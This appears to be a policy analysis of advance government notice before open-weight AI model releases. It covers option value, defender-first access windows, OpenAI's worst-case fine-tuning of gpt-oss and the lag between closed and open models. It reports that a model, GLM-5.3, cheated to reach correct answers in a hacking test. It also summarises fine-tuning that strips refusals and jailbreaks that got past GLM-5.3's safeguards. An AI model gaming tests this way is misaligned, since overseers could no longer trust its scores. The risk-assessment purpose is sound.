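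Option value is what a decision maker gains by keeping a choice open while information comes in. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a hypothetical forest. Over two periods, keeping the forest yields 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it for farmland yields 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a planner who can wait a period before deciding gets 40 more on average than one who must commit today to keeping the forest, because the planner who waits can get 140 instead of 60 if the forest holds nothing valuable. Clearing the forest today gives up the chance of 320, whatever anyone discovers later.

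Waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is hard to reverse and the decision maker can learn something in the meantime. The OECD chapter adds that irreversibility comes in degrees. A cleared forest, for example, may grow back in a poorer form. This is also true of model releases, since withdrawing a model from an API doesn't undo all the harm and taking down published weights can still prevent some.

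### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a new model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous capability, which would cause 100 units of harm for each month people can use the model. Behind an API, the provider notices the problem and withdraws the model after 2 months, so a dangerous model does 200 units of harm. If the weights are published, the harm continues for 12 months, until substitutes make the model irrelevant, and totals 1,200 units. Multiplying by the 5% chance gives an expected harm of 10 units for the API and 60 for the weights.

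Suppose the government gets notice, reviews the model before release, and can stop the release if it finds a danger. If the review catches half of the dangerous cases, it saves 5 units on average for the API and 30 for the weights. If the delay loses 10 units, the review is worth doing for the weights but not for the API.

The saving from the review is the chance of danger multiplied by the share of dangerous cases the review stops, the monthly harm, and the number of months the harm would have lasted. Only the number of months differs between the two release modes here. The harm lasts six times as long for open weights, so the review saves six times as much. Each month of harm adds 2.5 units to the saving, which exceeds the review's cost if the harm would last more than 4 months.

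So far the example leaves out the good that the model does. Suppose that is worth 100 units in either release mode. The government then faces these expected totals:

| Release mode | Release at once | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| API deployment | 90 | about 83 |
| Open-weight release | 40 | about 58 |

Reviewing a model before publishing its weights is better than publishing them at once, even though immediate publication does more good than harm and would pass a simple cost-benefit test. Review loses 10 units to delay and another 2.5 in benefits from the 2.5% of releases it stops, but it cuts the expected harm from 60 to 30.

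*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives the general rule that a decision maker should go ahead now only if the expected net benefit is greater than the value of learning plus the value of being able to go ahead later without learning anything. For the weights, releasing later without learning would be worth 30 and learning adds about 28, for a total of about 58, which is more than the 40 from releasing at once. For the API, learning adds only about 3 to the 80 from releasing later, and the total of about 83 is less than the 90 from releasing at once.

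A real review would also stop some harmless models. If it wrongly stopped one in ten, the loss would grow by roughly 9 units, and the review would still be worthwhile for an open-weight release. The benefits could also differ by release mode, and the larger they are, the more we would lose by delaying.

### What closes the gap

The six-to-one ratio depends on assumptions that may be wrong for a particular model. Changing any one of them can make the review equally valuable in both release modes:

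| Change to the example | Saving for the API | Saving for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 30 |
| Substitutes for the weights arrive after 2 months | 5 | 5 |
| API harm goes unnoticed for 12 months | 30 | 30 |
| The review catches one in twelve dangerous open-weight models | 5 | 5 |

If substitutes arrive early, the marginal risk of the weights disappears early too. How soon they arrive depends partly on the capability lag, which *Do closed models already give the warning?* examines.

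Harm that goes unnoticed after an API deployment also closes the gap with open-weight releases, because it makes advance notice of the API deployment more valuable. Criminal misuse could easily go unnoticed, since it is harder to detect than GPT-4o's sycophancy was. Theft of the weights would have a similar effect.

A review might catch fewer dangerous open-weight models because testers have to anticipate what downloaders will do to them. One in twelve is an extreme figure, chosen to make the savings equal. A smaller difference in catch rates would narrow the gap in savings without closing it. If the review caught a quarter of dangerous open-weight models and half of dangerous API models, it would still save 15 units for the open-weight release and 5 for the API deployment.

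Advance notice prevents no harm from either open-weight or API releases if officials can't stop or change the release and nobody uses the warning to prepare. This is true however long the harm would last. *Information and the concept of option value* argues that option value can't exceed the value of information in the overall decision. Information has no such value if it changes no decision, even when the danger is enormous.

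Officials who can't stop a release may still limit the damage. Suppose notice gives defenders enough time to reduce the monthly harm by a tenth. That prevents 1 unit of harm for the API and 6 for the weights. Neither reduction would justify a delay with a downside of 10 units, but notice doesn't always require a delay. A developer can write to the government while it is still preparing the launch, and then even a small reduction in harm may be worth the effort.

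### Learning without releasing

Some things about a model are hard to learn until people are using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which means scaling up a technology and seeing what happens, from learning by waiting. Learning by doing risks irreversibly expanding something dangerous, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

In one mathematical model, a firm can expand a technology but never shrink it, and may know more than the regulator about the risks. The regulator provably gets the best worst-case result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. An API provider can expand in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Publishing weights makes them available to everyone in one step, so any such limit has to apply before publication.

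Charlier argues in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the usual reason for caution can disappear if only the irreversible step can produce new information, because then we learn nothing by waiting. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms. Open weights partly fit this description, because nobody can fully predict what thousands of downloaders will build. But testers can learn a good deal without releasing the weights, by fine-tuning a model for harmful use, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or by watching how customers use it through an API.

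Waiting can also do damage. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate change, which continues while governments wait for better science. Delaying an AI model can hurt defenders, as OpenAI complained in the case of GPT-5.6.

### Who does withholding delay?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a welfare model around this problem. A social planner chooses among four policies for a model that already exists and that both attackers and defenders could use:

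- Controlled access keeps the model behind an API or gives it only to approved users.
- A defender-first window gives the model to selected defenders, then publishes the weights with safeguards.
- Safeguarded open weights go public at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights go public at once with few safeguards.

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal weights, distill a hosted model, buy API access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. A small organisation that defends its own systems often can't. Commey treats the time each group needs to get a substitute as random, with a constant rate of success. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so on average adversaries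 wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43.

With those rates, 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year of withholding. If both groups found the released model equally useful, publishing the weights would therefore add more to the defenders' capabilities. Different rates can reverse this result. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries get substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, so publication after a year adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' capabilities. Commey's model also includes opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get the capability and so gain nearly all of it from publication.

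### How long a head start takes

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries get a substitute and before the weights come out. Commey derives the chance of this:

μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^−(μ+λ)τ)

Here μ is the rate at which selected defenders finish deploying, λ is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries get substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes within the window.

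The baseline sets μ at 2.5 a year, so deployment takes nearly five months on average, and λ at 0.95. The formula then gives these chances of a successful head start:

| Length of window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% |
| 30 days | 18% |
| 90 days | 42% |
| 1 year | 70% |
| No deadline | 72% |

A 30-day window usually fails because defenders run out of time. Adversaries have less than an 8% chance of getting a substitute in that period. Defenders would have to deploy in about six weeks on average to have an even chance. But a longer window doesn't help much when adversaries are fast. With λ at 4 and μ at 0.5, defenders finish first only about 11% of the time, even if the window never closes.

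Some defenders are much faster than the baseline assumes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates straight to users. A hospital that relies on old equipment from several suppliers would probably take longer.

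Landolt and colleagues are also more optimistic about windows in general. In their game, a laboratory chooses when to give a model to each side, and then a defender and an attacker race over the same software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only needs a working exploit, and can sometimes work one out from the patch. The attacker therefore still has fewer steps to complete if both sides get the model at once, while both are left with older tools if the laboratory withholds it. Releasing it to the defender first gives the defender a temporary advantage, much like the 90 days that security researchers customarily give a software company before they publish a flaw.

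In their game, the attacker stays a generation behind until the public release, whereas Commey's adversary may find a substitute during the window. This makes the window look better than it would if attackers had other sources. Their estimates of what AI adds to each side also come from a panel of language models, so the game supports giving defenders access first but doesn't establish how many days they need.

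### How the policies rank

To rank the four policies, Commey adds up the benefits of each over time, then subtracts the harm and a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. Later years count for less. The scores have no natural unit, and only the differences between them matter. Commey also tries 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, such as the amount of misuse and the speed of deployment, and records which policy ranks first in each.

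| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The winning window in the baseline lasts 1.72 years, far longer than any notice period under discussion in the United States. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. Putting a 30-day window into the same equations gives a score of about −1.113, practically the same as the score for publishing safeguarded weights at once. A short window gives up some of the benefits of open access before most defenders have deployed anything. At the baseline, a window has to last about three and a half months to score better than immediate publication.

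These scores depend on invented inputs, which Commey labels "illustrative assumptions". The shares in the table also depend on the ranges of values Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities. With narrower ranges, controlled access comes first in only 7.7% of combinations. With wider ones, its share rises to 32.3%, close to the 33.4% for safeguarded open weights. The share for controlled access also depends heavily on how much opportunistic misuse Commey assumes. It is 38.2% when misuse falls in the top quarter of its range, but only 2.5% when misuse falls in the bottom quarter.

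The model's baseline assumption that removable safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse looks too favourable to open weights, because unskilled users can download a version that somebody else has altered. If the safeguards prevented no misuse and the other inputs stayed the same, the score for safeguarded open weights would fall to about −2.2 and controlled access would rank first.

The model can't show how much irreversibility matters, because Commey sets the penalty for it by hand, at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted ones and zero for controlled access. The model also leaves out option value, because the laboratory commits to a policy and a release date in advance and can't stop the release, whatever defenders discover during the window. The tiny difference between a 30-day window and immediate publication therefore measures only the value of preparation.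 A 30-day review that could stop a dangerous release could be worth much more, as in the invented example, where all of the benefit comes from stopping releases.

Better estimates would need data that nobody has collected. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from attackers who could act only after a public release. The capability lag between closed and open models doesn't measure these delays, because a model can be available for months before a particular attacker or defender can use it. Until such data exist, Commey suggests tying a defender-first window to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, since a fixed number of days may pass without anyone becoming safer.

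## What could a government do with notice of an open-weight release?

Officials who hear about an open-weight release in advance have four main options: test the model, ask the developer to change it, ask for a slower release, or warn the people who defend likely targets.

To test the model properly, officials need the weights, or at least a way to fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, as well as specialists, hardware and time. To ask for changes, they need a specific finding and enough time for the developer to retrain the model and test it again. A slower release could mean a later date or a hosted-first release, in which the developer offers the model through an API before publishing the weights. The developer can then watch how people use the model while it can still be withdrawn. Warning defenders takes the least cooperation. Officials only need to know roughly what the model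 can do, and they don't need the developer's consent unless they have promised to keep its plans confidential.

A government can ask for any of this without legal power, and developers sometimes agree, as OpenAI did when the White House wanted a staggered launch of GPT-5.6. But officials need legal power to demand the weights from an unwilling developer or to forbid publication, and they need it before the release date. If an order came three days after the launch of an open-weight model, as the one against Fable 5 did, people could still use every copy they had already downloaded.

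### Testing for the worst case

Testers of an API model can examine what customers will get, including the provider's filters, while testers of open weights have to assume that somebody will switch off the filters, train away the refusals and perhaps teach the model new skills. Tse and colleagues therefore treat adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers train the model to be as dangerous as possible, as a necessary test before an open-weight release. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards makes a bigger difference in larger models, so tests of the unaltered model may become more misleading as models grow.

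Nobody can try every alteration, because fine-tuning attacks alone can vary in their data, length and training method. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that safeguards which withstand some attacks fail against others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

Tests can also miss dangerous capabilities. If testers fail to get a model to do something dangerous, someone with better data or a better method may still succeed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can reveal a dangerous AI system but "cannot show that it is safe".

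### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how it tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, with about 117 billion weights. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reports that OpenAI postponed the release in June 2025 for what Sam Altman called "something unexpected and quite amazing". In July, a week before the planned launch, OpenAI postponed it again to run safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes Altman as explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published the models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

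In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI played the attacker in their tests. They assumed the attacker was a skilled group that couldn't build such a model from scratch but could collect specialist data and spend at least a million dollars on computing. The researchers trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants. They first rewarded it for answering dangerous requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without harming its general ability. Then they made two specialised versions.

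The biology version learned to search the web and trained on expert biology questions. It was also trained to find mistakes that o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, had inserted into laboratory protocols. The hacking version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.

Wallace and colleagues compared these versions with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The main results come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which tested slightly different versions of the model.

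| Test | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | About 20% for experts | Above the experts; the released model scored about 0% because it refused |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two, about level with o3 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below the median expert and o3 |
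| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the strong expert and o3 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Not measured | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Not measured | 0% without hints, like every model tested |

The biology training clearly helped, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use the web. The hacking training made little difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and it failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

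OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets before the original training. This had no clear effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the reduction. A government that asks a developer to cut dangerous training data would therefore have to check that the change works.

### Rivals, reviewers and the decision to publish

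OpenAI also wanted to know how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, gave the fine-tuned model four further tests. The model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web access, and about the same as o3 on average. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss while the tests were still running. The comparison probably still overstated that risk, because OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the rival models for harm.

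Low marginal risk is less reassuring than it sounds. If every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each release can seem to add little risk while the overall risk rises towards a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its methods: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. For instance, it added training data on debugging protocols and a new test with protocols the model couldn't have seen online.

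According to METR (2025), the review was narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve its account, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. When METR asked for clear criteria for the High threshold, OpenAI said it had set internal ones in advance but did not share them. METR could therefore check how OpenAI tested the model, but not whether those criteria were sensible.

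OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field, even after fine-tuning, and the company went ahead.

### What the tests left open

The tests support the conclusion that a skilled group using OpenAI's methods in mid-2025 could not push gpt-oss much beyond o3, but Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why others might do better. The researchers used simple tools and small training sets, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not try further training on the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the biology tests used harmless substitutes for the steps of a real attack, so the scores could overstate or understate the danger.

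METR describes another route to misuse that OpenAI left out. A biotechnology company with more money than the assumed attacker could retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the result, and someone else could then misuse that version. The original developer would have to predict what both criminals and well-funded, well-meaning users will build.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. As of March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* had identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Z.AI's vetted partners examined GLM-5.3 before its weights came out in August 2026, but outside testing doesn't necessarily include worst-case testing. A government without notice and access may therefore lack the evidence it needs, because nobody has published it.

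### Release zones and attacker profiles

Two proposals from 2026 would make such evidence easier to use. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones, according to the risk that remains after safeguards:

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even after likely modifications | Full publication of the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting platforms | Restricted or staged, for example through an API or to vetted researchers |
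| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspended until the developer has reassessed it |

The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. The same model could be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable after defenders have improved their systems. Tse and colleagues also want the warning levels set at a lower measured capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open-weight model can't rely on filters or account checks.

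Notice would be most useful in the yellow zone, where the choice between publishing and hosting is open. Developers and governments would consider the same four factors, but the framework sets the boundaries by "holistic judgment", not a formula, so a developer in a hurry and a cautious government could put the same model in different zones.

Zhang's proposal, a master's project at Tsinghua University, deals with the question of who might misuse the model. Developers often leave this vague, so nobody can tell which attackers a reassuring test result covers. Zhang wants them to describe the assumed attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis plan before they see the data. The description would cover six attributes:

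- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as virology
- organizational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

OpenAI, for example, estimated 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues note that a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws on its own machines could make that many. Someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's live network probably couldn't, so the same test score is worrying about the first kind of attack but fairly reassuring about the second.

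An attacker profile can also be too narrow. Unskilled attackers can download versions of a model from which experts have already removed the guardrails, so testers who assume an unskilled attacker should start from one of those versions.

### Is 30 days enough?

The White House order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of access, or about 21 business days. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI told reviewers to suggest only improvements that it could make in 14 business days. A government that allowed as long for improvements would have about seven business days left to receive the model, run the first tests and decide what to do. OpenAI also had a head start, because it had drafted its method and tried it on o4-mini before the reviewers saw it.

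Thirty days is probably enough for an experienced team to run tests it has already prepared, but probably too short to design new tests and recruit biologists to write the questions. The developer would also struggle to fix a serious problem in the time left after testing. Many defenders would need longer to act on a warning, as Commey's head-start calculation suggests. Officials can gain time by starting before the model is finished. Wallace and colleagues did most of their work on a near-final version with abilities similar to the final model's.

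Even a careful test result can go out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power on each answer. People can apply new techniques to old weights. Better search tools could also make an old model more capable, given how much web access helped gpt-oss in biology. Officials may therefore learn that a model has become more dangerous only after its weights are public.

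Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest after any material change in training, tools or release mode. A model that passed its tests as an API service would therefore need retesting before its developer published the weights. After publication, a government that has already built tests for the original model could run them on popular altered versions and warn defenders if the results are worse.

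### What a useful notice would contain

For a model near the frontier, a useful notice would include:

- the planned date and release mode, with the length of any hosted-first period
- the weights of a near-final version, which officials can run and fine-tune on secure machines
- the developer's worst-case test results, including the alterations it tried, the data and computing power it used, and the number of attempts it allowed
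- the attacker it assumed, described by Zhang's six attributes
- the pass marks it set before testing and the reasons for them
- a comparison with existing open and closed models, which the developer updates if a rival comes out before the release
- the specific dangers that defenders should prepare for, and how much officials may tell them

The weights matter most because they let officials check the developer's claims and try attacks the developer didn't think of. The pass marks would fill the gap METR found. This would be far too much paperwork for most open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues point out that even the ten most downloaded differ substantially in capability and risk, and Tse and colleagues would ask only for simplified tests of models well below the frontier.

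A developer may refuse to hand over its weights early because it fears a leak. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a possible partial substitute, a zero-knowledge proof, which could show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model got a certain score on a test. This would stop a developer from inventing a score. It wouldn't show that the test was any good, and it would cover altered versions of the model only if the developer had made and tested them.

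## Do closed models already give the warning?

Dangerous abilities have mostly appeared in closed models first. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, governments learned that an AI system could build sophisticated software exploits without human help, and they could expect open-weight models to catch up. A separate notice before each open-weight release may therefore give officials little information they couldn't have worked out months earlier.

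This is an objection to step 4 of the argument, which holds that notice is worth more before an open-weight release. People who make it don't have to oppose notice in general, and they have a reason to want notice of API deployments, because their reasoning depends on governments hearing about closed models early and testing them well.

### NTIA's advice in 2024

In its 2024 report, NTIA called the capability lag the "policymaking runway" and advised the US government to measure it. Officials would test closed models that were ahead of the best open ones to predict what open models could do next. For each risk, they would choose warning signs, the level at which each sign should worry them, and possible responses. NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting weights at the time, but it wanted to keep the option. It also noted that restrictions work best before an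 ability appears in any open-weight model. The plan therefore works only if officials spot a danger and act before open models catch up.

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had set out the idea of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what substitutes already allow, earlier that year. Zhang notes that many risk analyses rely on this idea, but that people often struggle to agree on a baseline. The baseline matters a great deal for Z.AI's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026. It added nothing new compared with the best closed models, because Mythos Preview had been slightly better at hacking since April. But it added a lot to what criminals could use, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders.

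Since NTIA wrote in 2024, closed models have become worse substitutes for open-weight ones for attackers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. There is also better evidence of danger from open weights. NTIA said the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks, but CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now test leading open-weight models and publish the results. The Decoder quotes AISI's finding that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone gives it initial access.

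### How long is the lag?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before a model's weights came out a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score. The scores come from an index of general ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Earlier lags at release were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

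The research group Epoch AI has separately measured hacking ability by combining several cybersecurity tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165. In October, Epoch therefore estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models.

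In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the UK institute AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. One of these attacks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and one almost seven months old on the 32-step attack. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which used three new networks with stronger defences, AISI says that the lag has since "broadly held".

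CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, and its hacking results agree with the British ones. It found that the model's general ability was further behind, at about the level of a closed model from December 2025.

| Closed model | Open-weight model of similar ability | Time between them | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost 7 months | AISI, long attack |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI, general ability |
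| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months | AISI, short hacking tasks |
| GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 to 5 months | Epoch AI, hacking |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | About 5 months | AISI, long attacks |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | About 6 months | Raschka, general ability |
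| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | About 2 months | Raschka, general ability |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the lag to different end dates. Epoch counted back from October, but GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, four to five months after the closed models it nearly matched. The shorter figure is the one that matters for warning, because it is the time defenders had before anyone could download a model with similar ability. The longer figure is how far behind the best open-weight model was in October, and that lag kept growing until a better open-weight model came out.

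The lag also depends on the skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind in general ability but about five months behind in long cyberattacks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, completed 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack on average, while the best US models completed 28.5, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The Decoder reports that on another set of 41 tasks, the leading US models achieved full exploits in 20 and Kimi K3 in none. Officials who watched only a general index would have overestimated Kimi K3's hacking ability, and they could just as easily underestimate another model's.

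Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers train on the public questions or on very similar material. Open-weight models also did badly when Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart say the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, where the closed models did best. High scores can also come from cheating, which Pogorelec (2026) reports happened in an outside test of one model's hacking skills, in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

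Other errors make open-weight models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, whereas a serious attacker would. Open-weight models also cost less to run. One full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro is worse at hacking.

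All these measures count from the release of a closed model, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government that hears about those models before release gets a longer warning than these measures indicate.

### What a general warning leaves out

A closed model shows officials what is possible while its safeguards keep most attackers from using it fully. The open-weight equivalent has much weaker safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but the nonprofit SaferAI found much the same with the earlier GLM-5.2. It gave the model offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful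 uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Many attackers can therefore use an ability only once the weights are released, so the release date is what defenders most need to know.

A closed release doesn't reveal that date, or which model will be the first to catch up. In July, AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.AI could have given advance notice to specialists who were tracking the lag closely but couldn't tell a month ahead.

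Watching for large new training runs would not have helped much either. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.AI as saying that the model used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI also held back the weights after the announcement to finish its safety work. Outsiders therefore couldn't be sure of the release date.

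Some developers announce a release date for their weights without being legally required to. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The public had 12 days' notice and could test the model through the API before the weights were due. Such announcements reduce officials' need for private notice, but 12 days is short, and a developer can stop making them at any time.

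### Could the lag disappear?

The recent trend is unclear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months since January 2026, while AISI's figures for hacking fell and then levelled off. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives more reason to expect a shorter lag. Using METR's data on the length of tasks models can handle, measured by the time a person would need, Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind. It also estimates that their task length doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is weak, because Mozilla campaigns for open AI and small errors in either rate would change the date a lot, but it does show that officials can't count on today's lag lasting.

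An open-weight developer has already come close to leading overall. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index when it reached the API, ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Raschka used a different index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time and which shows a larger gap.

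A model can take the lead in a single skill more easily than overall. Zhang writes that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the best model at searching and browsing the web when it came out in January 2026. Since web access helped gpt-oss so much in biology, a lead in browsing could matter for biological misuse even if the model is behind in other skills.

Specialised biology models may have no closed forerunner. NTIA noted that some biological design tools have only a few hundred million weights, so a university laboratory could develop one. Officials can learn little from the latest closed chatbot about when such a laboratory will publish its next model.

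### When does the objection stop working?

A general warning is enough if its recipients can finish preparing before the weights come out. Hacking is the best test of this, because officials and companies had a clear warning in April 2026 and used it. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview. Uren (2026) reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told organisations to prepare. GLM-5.3 came out two months later.

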